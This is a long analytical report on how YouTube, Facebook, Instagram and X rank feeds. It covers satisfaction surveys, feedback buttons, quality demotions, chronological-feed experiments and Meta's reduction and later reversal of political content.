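|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Would rate the video highly | 270 | 280 | 550 (55%) |
| Answer the survey | 30 | 7 | 37 |
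| Answer and rate it highly | 27 | 3 | 30 (81%) |

The survey puts satisfaction at 81%, but the true figure is 55%. Testing the model on answers held back from training would not reveal the error, because those answers come from the same 37 people. A good model can correct much of the error by using viewing histories to distinguish fans from casual viewers, who rate the video differently. It cannot correct for differences that the histories don't show. To find those, YouTube would need answers from people who normally ignore its surveys, perhaps by paying a random sample of them. Its description of the method mentions no such check.

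One difficulty is that fans can inflate a video's ratings. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that people who follow a star are often "preaching to the choir" when they rate videos. She pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Groups of viewers also sometimes submit bad ratings as sabotage, and crowds disliked YouTube's own video reviewing 2018 to protest its policies for creators.

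Even a perfectly representative satisfaction survey would not measure whether a satisfied viewer had learned something false. As the former YouTube engineer Guillaume Chaslot said, "Users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth." YouTube's managers acknowledged this limitation of surveys in 2017. If someone said that a video calling the moon landing a hoax was one of the best they had seen that week, the new feature would recommend that video and others like it more widely. Goodrow said he would love the satisfaction measure to push such videos down, "but people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things".

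YouTube also acknowledged in 2021 that satisfying videos can be harmful, giving the example of viewers who are very satisfied by flat-Earth videos. It therefore uses a separate classifier to demote borderline content. Surveys can reduce recommendations of videos that people regret watching, which harm the product and sometimes the user, but they do little about videos that harm society and leave their viewers happy.

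### Do the feedback buttons work?

YouTube viewers can also give feedback without a survey by pressing "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" on a suggestion, disliking a video, or deleting it from their watch history. These controls test how much what people say affects recommendations when their past behaviour points the other way. Google's *Manage your recommendations & search results* promises only that feedback from the first two buttons "may be used to tune your recommendations".

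Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran the largest independent test. For *Does this button work?* (2022), 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded their YouTube recommendations and added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the four kinds of feedback or, for the control group, nothing.

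Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* defines a bad recommendation as one too similar to a video the person had rejected. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs of rejected and recommended videos, and Mozilla trained a model to judge the rest. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the bad recommendations that the assistants found in the control group, while "Not interested" prevented 11%.

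*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) reported a very different result for "Not interested". The researchers ran 139 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account first watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, criticism of religion, the American political left or the political right. It then spent 40 rounds using a single method to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a video before and after.

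| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Delete from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |

For accounts that only refreshed the homepage, the topic's share rose by 32% on average. Liu and colleagues had only five accounts for each combination of topic and method, so each topic's percentage is based on about 50 recommendations. On the alt-right topic, for instance, "Not interested" cut the unwanted recommendations from nine in 50 to none. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but the effect appeared in all four topics.

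Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Liu's accounts pressed the same button whenever the topic appeared and did nothing else, while Mozilla's volunteers went on using YouTube as usual. Some probably kept watching videos like those they had rejected. Liu also measured the homepage immediately after the last round, while Mozilla followed people for weeks or months. So a determined user can probably clear a topic from the homepage, but an ordinary user who presses a button now and then will notice much less change.

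Neither team found that the buttons had much effect on the recommendations beside a video. Liu and colleagues detected no significant change with any method, and Mozilla found the buttons less effective there than on the homepage. The video now playing seems to influence those recommendations more than the viewer's earlier feedback.

Mozilla calls the controls inadequate, which is a little harsh as a description of "Don't recommend channel". That button cut recommendations from the rejected channel itself from about 0.4% of the total to 0.1%. Similar videos aren't necessarily all unwanted either, since a person who rejects one Fox News clip may be happy to see another. Still, a channel should not keep appearing after someone has asked not to see it, and Mozilla doubts that people's later viewing explains all of the failures.

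Many people never use the controls. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults and estimated that 44% of YouTube's adult users in the United States did not know that "Not interested" existed. Only 35% knew about "Don't recommend channel". Mozilla's more visible button roughly doubled feedback, from 23 to 50 responses per 1,000 videos watched, excluding the heaviest users of the buttons. People did not watch significantly fewer videos. YouTube could therefore collect much more explicit feedback by making it easier to give.

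### A Twitter feed built from people's answers

Smitha Milli and colleagues tested what would happen if a feed directly followed people's survey answers. Their study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, was published in its final form in 2025 and used data from February 2023. They recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed.

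Participants saw all the tweets in random order. For each one they said what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they judged a tweet political, they also rated its leaning and said whether it attacked the other side.

The tweets Twitter picked expressed more anger than the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference relative to how much tweets typically vary. Among political tweets the gap was 0.75. Twitter's picks were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 in each case, and they left readers with a worse opinion of the other side. Readers liked Twitter's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The case against engagement is therefore much stronger for politics than for jokes or sport.

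Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's and contained fewer attacks on political opponents.

Most of the improvement, however, came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Ranking by what people said they wanted left attacks on their opponents about as common as before. By contrast, an earlier study on Facebook found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's bias towards their own racial or religious group. People may endorse their political loyalty on reflection, in which case asking them to reflect won't reduce it.

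The researchers also tried using hostility, rather than chance, to break ties between tweets with the same score. That greatly reduced attacks on opponents without filling the feed with more tweets from the reader's own side. Like YouTube's borderline classifier, this method worked by adding a judgement that the users had not made themselves.

The experiment gave stated preferences a large advantage by using each person's real answers, since a platform would have to predict almost all of them. A large handicap was that the third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets in a questionnaire instead of scrolling through a feed. No one published tweets in response to the new ranking,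 but if a platform adopted it, writers would have a reason to produce whatever readers say they want.

### What Pinterest and X say they want

Other companies have also announced goals beyond engagement. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has promoted using other signals, such as survey answers and judgements of quality. People who build rankers broadly agree that these signals have promise. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a day-long workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform. The paper found "much unrealized potential" in such signals, but also technical barriers that many platforms share, including a lack of good data and complicated trade-offs.

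According to *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024), Pinterest combined its predictions using a formula whose weights engineers set or tune by automated search, as Meta did. Adding a predicted survey answer to such a formula is easy, but its effect depends on its weight relative to clicks and saves. A company that says only that it uses other signals has not disclosed how much they count.

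Outsiders can check more at X because it has published ranking code. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X, has said that it aims to maximize "unregretted user-seconds". That would be close to valued watch time, since it counts time only if the user is glad to have spent it. But the published code does not show any such measure in use. Milli and colleagues note that in April 2023 the ranker predicted ten types of engagement, including reposts, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, all of which a user can regret.

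The main weights in the August 2026 release still reward engagement. The closest thing to a measure of regret is the penalty applied when a user is predicted to press "not interested", and by December it had shrunk slightly relative to the weight for a like. The new labels for posts that bait users into replying are more promising, because users may well regret those replies, but X may not be using the labels yet. X might also use a measure of regret to decide which experiments to keep, without putting it in the ranking formula. If so, it has not shown how it measures regret.

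A study of 715 X users suggests that the feed still falls short of the stated goal. For Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), researchers asked people about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds for the same values. Posts that clashed with a person's values were more likely to get into the algorithmic "For You" feed than posts that matched them. The researchers blame engagement-based ranking, because people are more likely to respond to posts they disagree with. But people don't necessarily regret seeing posts that clash with their values, since some enjoy an argument or want to know what opponents think.

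*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that lets people set a weight for each value on the same list and reorders their feed to match. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected the values they chose and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. Setting weights takes much less effort than rating every post. But Ziv Epstein, who led the study of X, warned that such a tool could produce feeds that merely echo a person's tastes. Milli and colleagues found the same weakness when they ranked tweets by stated preference.

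### What does YouTube optimize now?

Wu and colleagues, most of them Google engineers, give the most detailed recent account. YouTube replaced its weighted formula with a small neural network that learns to combine the predictions, first for the videos suggested beside the one playing and later for the homepage and Shorts, its feed of short videos. The network mainly maximizes "user satisfaction on watches", added up over time.

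The network scores each video roughly as follows:

score = c / (c + q) × (future satisfaction if the user clicks − future satisfaction if the user leaves)

Here c is the chance that a person looking at the video clicks on it, and q is the chance that they give up on the list at that point. The subtraction matters because someone who leaves the list may go to the homepage and find something better. When engineers set the value of leaving to zero, the satisfaction credited to suggestions beside videos rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. The credited satisfaction rose because the suggestions drew people away from videos they would have liked more.

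"Long-term" satisfaction covers a shorter period than the phrase suggests. The network learns from what users did over the past few days, and the engineers judged it in experiments lasting on the order of weeks. This approach would not detect that a user had decided after six months that YouTube was a waste of time.

Engineers still make the central choices. They define satisfaction, set minimum levels for secondary goals that Wu and colleagues do not name, and tune these settings in live experiments. Before they automated part of the balancing between goals, one change to the model's design shifted a secondary goal by 13%, though nobody had meant to change YouTube's priorities. Afterwards, the same change shifted it by about 1.5%.

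This account gives some support to Goodrow's 2026 testimony that YouTube is not designed to maximize time. It doesn't settle the question, because the engineers say only that their definition of satisfaction is similar to one in another paper. If their measure resembles valued watch time, a longer video still scores higher than a shorter one that people like equally well.

Outsiders cannot check which it is. YouTube told Reuters in 2017 that it released no satisfaction data for individual videos, and in 2021 it said its system "doesn't follow a set formula". Creators and marketing firms still publish formulas for how much YouTube rewards clicks, viewing time or satisfaction, but these are guesses based on their own channels' statistics. A creator can see that a video with high retention did well, but not what ratings YouTube predicted for it or which other videos it competed against.

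Researchers could still test the result without seeing the formula. Milli and colleagues used only a browser extension and a questionnaire to find out whether Twitter's users wanted the tweets its algorithm selected. In a similar study of YouTube, researchers could ask a representative group of viewers to rate the videos on their homepages, then ask some weeks later whether they were glad to have watched them.

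## What does a platform lose when it stops ranking by engagement alone?

A platform that gives weight to anything besides engagement risks losing some engagement, but estimates of the effect vary widely. YouTube says demoting one class of videos, tabloid content, raised watch time by half a percent. The head of Instagram says engagement can fall by half in feeds that don't rank posts by predicted engagement at all. These are very different changes, and both sources were describing their own products.

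The fullest collection of such results is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, in which Tom Cunningham and colleagues set out what the workshop participants believed and the public evidence for it. Several of them worked at Pinterest or LinkedIn, and they openly favour using non-engagement signals, so their reports of unpublished company tests deserve some caution.

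### Two weeks or two years

Companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They may also withhold a team's new features from a "holdback" group for six to twelve months to measure the features' combined effect. In three known cases, the early and later results pointed in opposite directions.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
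|---|---|---|
| YouTube demotes tabloid videos (2015) | Watch time 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time 0.5% higher over two and a half months |
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Use lower | Use higher after a year |
| Facebook drops some quality terms from its ranking | Impressions about 0.4% higher after a month | Activity lower after two years |

The later YouTube figure comes from the company's 2021 account, in which YouTube compares watch time with "when we didn't place any limits". That could mean a comparison group or the period before the change. It was probably a comparison group. YouTube's total watch time grew about tenfold between late 2012 and late 2016, or roughly 5% a month, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown a rise of more than 10%.

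Facebook's data scientists kept the notification test running for a year because they suspected that people who were more satisfied with fewer interruptions would eventually use the app more. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) reports that the loss in visits gradually shrank and then became a gain, as people began opening the app more often without a prompt. The post gives no percentages. Notifications are also separate from feed ranking, so the test is better evidence of how long such effects take to appear than of how much use a platform would lose by changing its ranking.

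Instagram found a way to avoid even the early loss. It had been choosing notifications by how likely people were to click on them, but many of those people would have opened the app anyway. The better measure is the difference a notification makes:

added visits = Pr(visit if sent) − Pr(visit if not sent)

Meta (2022) reported that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement, by targeting them according to how much each would raise the chance of a visit. Suppose a notification raises one person's chance of visiting from 89% to 90% and another's from 20% to 30%. A system that looks for likely clicks may favour the first person, but notifying the second adds ten times as many visits on average.

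In the third case in the table, Facebook removed a correction instead of adding one. Its ranking score includes quality terms, which raise or lower a post because of what it is rather than how a particular viewer may react. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of these terms. The biggest effect came from switching off the ones aimed at clickbait and "ads farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. A company relying on the first month's results would have removed the terms for everyone. This is the best evidence of the three because it comes from leaked documents and a journalist's book rather than a company's favourable account of its own decisions.

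A simple calculation shows how a loss can become a gain. Suppose a change immediately cuts each person's use by 0.5% but also reduces the share of users who quit each month from 1% to 0.8%. After m months, total use compared with the old version is:

0.995 × (0.992 / 0.990)ᵐ

With these invented figures, use is 0.4% lower after two weeks, the same after about two and a half months, and 1.9% higher after a year. A two-week test measures nearly all of the loss but very little of the gain, because by then the change has kept only about one extra user in every thousand.

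### Demoting posts that are "bad for the world"

Facebook made a different choice from YouTube's when a correction reduced use. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company surveyed users in 2020 about whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached many people. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts.

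In early tests, people saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions" (visits). The team then tried demoting more posts, but less strongly. This left a larger number of objectionable posts in people's feeds, but neither visits nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved this version.

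A hypothetical example suggests why Facebook lost less with the milder version. Suppose a post needs a score of 10 to appear in someone's feed, and two posts that users would call bad for the world are candidates. One scores 80 because this person is very likely to react to it, and the other scores 15. Cutting both scores to a tenth removes both posts. Halving them removes only the second, which the person would have missed less. If Facebook's milder demotion worked this way, it left the most engaging of the bad posts in people's feeds, probably including many of the widely seen ones that had alarmed its staff.

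Roose and colleagues don't report how far visits fell or how long the tests lasted. Visits might have recovered, as watch time did at YouTube, but no published result shows whether they would have. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that no feed change "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". That may be true, but the summary shows that a loss of visits was enough to make the team try again.

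Facebook's managers also considered harms that an A/B test cannot measure. Employees had built a way to demote "hate bait", posts that provoke hateful comments without breaking the rules. Two people told the reporters that Facebook limited it to groups because using it on pages would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, disputed that. He said this could unfairly punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that attackers could flood a page with toxic comments to reduce its reach.

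### Feeds in order of time

The largest measured losses come from experiments that showed users the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one such experiment, which assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. Over three months, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

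Some of that time went to competitors. Fortune (2023) reported that people spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. A company may therefore lose more by changing alone than if every platform had to change at once.

Engagement lost by moving toward a chronological feed doesn't seem to recover with time. In a 2018 Facebook test of a partly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. The experiments differ too much to combine into one trend, but neither shows the recovery that followed YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos.

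The benefits for users in the 2020 experiment were mixed. People on both platforms saw more political content, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Facebook users also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Users' political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly.

The ordinary feeds in the comparison used quality terms and other corrections as well as predicted likes and comments. Ordering posts by time removed all of these, which may explain why untrustworthy content rose even if engagement ranking promotes falsehoods. The 20% loss therefore reflects abandoning nearly the whole ranking system, and is a poor guide to what a platform would lose by reducing the weight of one signal. A commentary in Tech Policy Press makes a similar distinction. It says that chronological feeds may not improve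 social media, but that Facebook reduced bullying reports and views of misinformation by removing some of the incentives for engagement.

The experiment also changed only the participants' feeds. Their friends and the publishers they followed were still writing for an audience that mostly had ranked feeds. If everyone's feed changed, publishers might post less provocative material, or they might post more often to stay near the top.

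### From 20% to hours and revenue

A rough conversion shows the scale of a 20% loss. Assume that Facebook moved everyone to a time-ordered feed, that everyone reacted like the people in the 2020 experiment, and that use started at its late-2017 level of about a billion hours a day:

20% × 1 billion hours = 200 million hours a day

That is almost nine minutes per person, and four times the cut that Facebook announced in January 2018. The estimate could be well off, since Americans who joined a study during an election may not resemble Facebook's users worldwide. Companies watch tiny percentages closely because even half a percent of a billion hours a day is 5 million hours.

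If Facebook earned the same from every hour of use, it would also lose 20% of its advertising revenue from that time. But revenue does not always fall when engagement does. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost completely turned off feed ranking for 0.05% of users, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). Those users engaged less and hid 50% more posts. They also saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented. Yet Facebook made more money from them, because they scrolled further to find something interesting and saw more ads.

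Techdirt argues that a company interested only in profit would consider turning its ranking off. That would make sense only if the extra revenue lasted, and Techdirt concedes that annoyed users might eventually leave. The revenue figures may come from the same 2018 test in which time spent was still falling after ten days. They leave out any settlement payments that a change to the ranking might help the company avoid.

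### Instagram's warning to Australia

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, estimated a larger loss of engagement than any of these experiments found. On 10 September 2026, he told Australian reporters that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He argued that posts from companies, brands and publishers drown out posts from creators and, even more, those from friends. "The average user experience gets much worse," he said (Schoon, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*).

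Mosseri, Instagram's chief, had an obvious interest in the answer, because Australia was consulting on a law that would require platforms to let users turn off algorithmic recommendations. He was speaking at the launch of a Meta series in which celebrities discuss how algorithms help them explore their interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*). Australia's communications minister, Annika Wells, has argued that platforms optimize for engagement "because the longer we stay, the more valuable we are" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*).

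Constantin points out that the law's supporters want people to spend less time on these apps, so Mosseri's figure is the result they want. This is a good reply to his claim about engagement, but it doesn't answer his claim about satisfaction. If people like a chronological feed much less, that counts against making everyone use one, whatever it does to Meta's revenue. But none of these reports gives a satisfaction score or describes the tests behind Mosseri's claims.

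Independent evidence supports the direction of Mosseri's claims better than their size. The 2020 experiment found that time spent on Instagram fell by 10%, not 50%. Both figures could be right if Mosseri meant likes and comments, or the most extreme result, and Instagram has also changed since 2020. On satisfaction, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users only slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones. Experiments also assign the unranked feed to people who may not want it, whereas under an opt-out law, the people who switch will presumably be those who least mind losing the ranking.

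Constantin also blames Instagram for the flood of brand posts, arguing that professional accounts learned to post in volume because of its ranked feed. That is less convincing, because a chronological feed always puts the newest post at the top, which gives those accounts an even simpler reason to post often.

### Why some corrections cost so little

The corrections that lost platforms the least engagement mostly removed things that annoyed the people who saw them. Someone who gets fewer pointless notifications or clickbait headlines has a reason to stay. But a post that is bad for the world may not bother its reader. Cunningham and colleagues note that several workshop participants had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" A person can disapprove of a post and still open the app to see more like it. If people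 do this, demoting such posts may lower visits even over several years, because the harm falls partly on others.

The size of the change matters too. If a platform demotes one class of content, the direct loss of viewing is:

loss = share of viewing × fraction removed × fraction not replaced

In 2019 YouTube said that borderline videos made up less than 1% of what Americans watched. Removing 70% of that viewing would have cut total watch time by less than 0.7%, even if people had watched nothing else instead. If they had spent 80% of the freed time on other videos (an invented figure), the loss would have been below 0.14%. The actual demotion affected only some of the routes to those videos, so the direct loss of watch time should have been smaller still. A time-ordered feed, by contrast, changes the position of almost every post. Facebook's strong demotion was between these two in scope,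 but it targeted posts that users were more likely to dislike when many people had seen them, so it could affect a lot of viewing.

Longer tests help only when a change has a delayed benefit. They showed one for fewer notifications and less clickbait, and YouTube's 20% fall in views in 2012 also reversed. Experiments with chronological feeds showed nothing similar. But companies rarely have a reason to continue a test that is losing them visits, so some corrections may have seemed to reduce visits for good only because the tests ended too soon. Selective publication also skews the public record. YouTube and Meta published their successes with tabloid videos and notifications, while the public learned about the "bad for the world" experiment from a leak.

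Most of the evidence that platforms recover what they lose by ranking on other signals is still private. Workshop participants generally believed that many quality measures significantly increase long-term retention. Several platforms also said that at least one of their predicted survey answers correlated with retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. A correlation would not show that changing the ranking makes people stay, because contented users may give better ratings and stay longer either way.

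### Benefits that are harder to measure

Companies can measure lost visits precisely, but they often struggle to measure what they gained in return. The easiest benefits to detect are changes in what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would say they were "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. It later tried predicting dislike from small signals, such as people pressing the X in the corner of a post. This reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10% and raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3%. Cunningham and colleagues don't say what either change did to visits.

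Effects on people's lives are much harder to find. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to test whether its switch to meaningful social interactions (MSI) made people feel better, a test that press accounts of the switch don't describe. It compared people who had the new ranking to a group that had gone without it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Another test that year found a 0.5% increase in the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction.

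This doesn't prove that MSI was harmless or useless. Ranking experiments typically change broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting such a small change takes a very large sample. A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people, such as those with eating disorders whose feeds fill with diet videos.

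## Which corrections were later weakened or reversed?

A company will be tempted to undo a correction if it can count the visits lost but can barely measure the benefits. Meta publicly reversed one in January 2025, when it announced that it would bring back the political content it had been reducing in people's feeds since 2021. YouTube has also loosened some of its rules, but it is harder to establish whether it still demotes borderline videos as it did in 2019.

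In these years, both companies changed their removal rules, which determine what may stay on the platform, as well as their ranking, which determines how many people see what stays. The two kinds of change are easy to confuse.

### Precautions for one election

Facebook took some temporary precautions around the US presidential election of November 2020. In October it stopped recommending civic and political groups to American users, according to The Verge Today. In November it changed its feed ranking to improve what it called "news ecosystem quality". *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* cites a study of this change based on the desktop browsing records of 1.3 million Americans. Daily visits to low-quality publishers fell, but their monthly traffic hardly changed. This could mean that the measure was short-lived or that it was weak.

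Facebook made the pause on group recommendations permanent in January 2021. Mark Zuckerberg told investors he wanted to "turn down the temperature". But the company withdrew other protections, according to *Facebook Election Backsliding*, the campaign group Accountable Tech's list of press reports from before the 2022 midterm elections. Facebook broke up its civic integrity team in early December 2020, before Donald Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

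Katie Harbath, who had run Facebook's election work, later told The Wall Street Journal that the company should examine whether it could have done more to prevent the violence. She agreed that Facebook did not deserve sole blame, but said "there should be more soul-searching". Andy Stone, the company's spokesman, replied that Facebook had invested heavily in preparing for the election.

No one has shown that a different feed would have prevented the attack. Harbath's criticism doesn't depend on such proof, because the dispute over the result continued for two months after the vote, and precautions designed for an election can end while there is still danger.

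### Turning politics down

On 10 February 2021 Facebook announced that it would show less political content to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and soon afterwards in the United States. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) explained that people did not want politics to take over their feeds. The tests exempted official health and government sources. At the time, Facebook said politics made up about 6% of what Americans saw. In November 2022 it edited the original announcement to say 3%, so a reader today could easily mistake 3% for the share before the tests began.

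At the end of August 2021, Facebook changed how it ranked political posts in some of the tests. It gave less weight to how likely a user was to comment on or share a post, and more to how likely the user was to react negatively, for instance in feedback to Facebook. Internal documents show that it went further than it had announced: "We take away all weight" for predicted comments and shares, reads one passage, which Techdirt quotes from a Wall Street Journal investigation. Staff considered this "defensible" because Facebook did not have to judge anyone's viewpoint. The change still depended on software to recognize political posts, which had been the weakness of Facebook's similar fix in 2020.

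Meta's leaders wanted to go further, and in late 2021 Zuckerberg and the board chose the most drastic of a range of options, demoting posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. The Wall Street Journal, which revealed the decision in January 2023, reported that Meta's leaders were tired of endless accusations of political bias and censorship.

The company tried the stronger demotion in the United States and Canada, and the results were poor:

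- Content from CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs*.
- Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less.
- Complaints about misinformation rose.
- Donations through Facebook's charity fundraisers fell in the first half of 2022.

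Reputable publishers may have suffered more because they cover more politics. As a hypothetical example, if a demotion cut views of political posts by 70% and didn't affect other posts, an outlet that gets 80% of its views from politics would lose 56% of them. One that gets 20% from politics and the rest from celebrity gossip would lose 14%. Because the demotion applies regardless of accuracy, it can make the average news post people see less reliable, even if every false political claim also loses views.

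Facebook's researchers had warned of something like this in an internal presentation. They reported that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they already saw, but disliked divisiveness and misinformation. The demotion also did not help Facebook's reputation, since about 60% of American users thought the company was bad for politics both before and after.

Zuckerberg ended the stronger demotion by the end of June 2022, after an internal analysis found its cost "high and inefficient". On 19 July Meta announced that it had reduced the weight of comments and shares on political posts worldwide. In the two test countries this was much milder than the demotion Meta had just ended, although it looked like a tightening to the public.

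Reduced use can't fully explain which version Facebook kept. Techdirt notes that people also used Facebook less when it stopped giving weight to comments and shares, and the company accepted that loss. It abandoned the version that annoyed users and hurt publishers without improving people's opinion of Facebook.

### What the milder version did

News lost much of its audience even without the strongest demotion. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm* analysed 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations. Average reactions per post fell by 78%, from about 2,400 in the year to March 2021 to about 520 from mid-2023. The news organizations did not post less, and reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the NFL, rose over the same period. The two sharpest drops came in 2022 and 2023, close to further changes Meta had announced.

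The 78% figure is measured from a high point, because the earlier period included a presidential election. Measured from the average of about 1,550 reactions per post in the two years before April 2020, the fall is about two-thirds. Reactions are also only a rough guide to how many people saw a post. But the contrast with non-news pages makes it hard to attribute the fall to a general loss of interest in Facebook.

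Low-quality outlets lost the most in this study, the opposite of what Facebook found in early 2022. The two results cover different periods and use different measures. Low-quality outlets also had more to lose because they drew the most reactions around elections, and all the outlets fell to about the same level during the years of reduced political content.

Publishers described similar losses. Courier Newsroom published 14.5% more posts in October 2022 but reached 42.5% fewer people on Facebook, and Mother Jones's reach fell 35% in 2022, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center. The measure was meant to calm the feed, but it led some publishers to turn to sensational crime stories instead.

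The best evidence from outside the United States comes from Italy. *A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) examined 2.5 million Facebook posts from 2021 to 2025, using view counts that Meta provides to researchers. The groups studied included members of parliament who won seats in both 2018 and 2022, and "extremists", Giglietto's term for pages that mostly attack institutions, the mainstream media and COVID vaccines.

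| | Re-elected MPs | "Extremist" pages |
|---|---|---|
| Views per post, January–September 2021 | 53,368 | 12,529 |
| Views per post, January 2023–March 2025 | 14,869 | 9,484 |
| Views per post, from March 2025 | 34,918 | 9,218 |
| Total weekly views, January–September 2021 | 127.5 million | 43.4 million |
| Total weekly views, January 2023–March 2025 | 25.1 million | 49.3 million |

The MPs' views per post fell by 72% and have since recovered to 65% of their old level. The fall began in September 2021, ten months before Meta said that it had applied the policy worldwide. Giglietto also found no mention of the policy in Meta's reports to the European Union under the Digital Services Act.

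The extremist pages gained total views because they posted 62% more often. Giglietto suggests they may have been compensating for lower visibility. But their posting grew even faster after Meta reversed the policy, when they had less reason to compensate, so something else probably drove much of the increase. The reversal did not obviously help them either, since their views per post kept falling.

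### Instagram, Threads and the reversal

In 2024 Meta extended the policy to Instagram and Threads, its text-based rival to X. According to KQED, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the change would affect recommendations, such as suggested accounts and the Explore page. Posts from accounts people already followed would appear as before, and anyone who wanted more political recommendations could change a setting. Fast Company Middle East reported that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, said Meta was doing what its critics had always asked for by reducing its influence on politics.

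On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would phase political content back into Facebook, Instagram and Threads, with a more "personalized" approach. The wording of Facebook's own political content setting shows that the default was reversed. In September 2024 Meta told users that they might see more politics if they switched away from the default, but in May 2025 it told them that they would see less if they turned the default off.

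Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, which dates from September 2025 and is still its stated policy in 2026, says that Meta will treat politics "more like other types of content". Its apps may again recommend political posts from accounts a person doesn't follow. Meta doesn't give the ranking weights, but if political posts are now ranked like other posts, predicted comments and shares presumably raise their scores again, as they did before 2021.

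The Italian figures are weak evidence of this. The re-elected MPs' posts drew about four comments per thousand views before the policy and about eleven after its reversal. Meta may now be showing these posts mainly to people who are likely to argue about them, although livelier politics could also explain the increase.

In the United States, average reactions to news posts almost doubled, from 633 to 1,193, around the time of the announcement. Only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. Trump was also returning to office, so the new ranking may not account for the whole increase.

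### Was the policy a mistake, or had the politics changed?

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) defended Meta's reversal, saying it was time to "get back to our roots around free expression" and complaining that governments and traditional media had pushed for more and more censorship. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company's moderation had become too restrictive and produced many errors. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta later told European regulators that its looser rules would allow more debate on social issues and "reduce possible over-enforcement".

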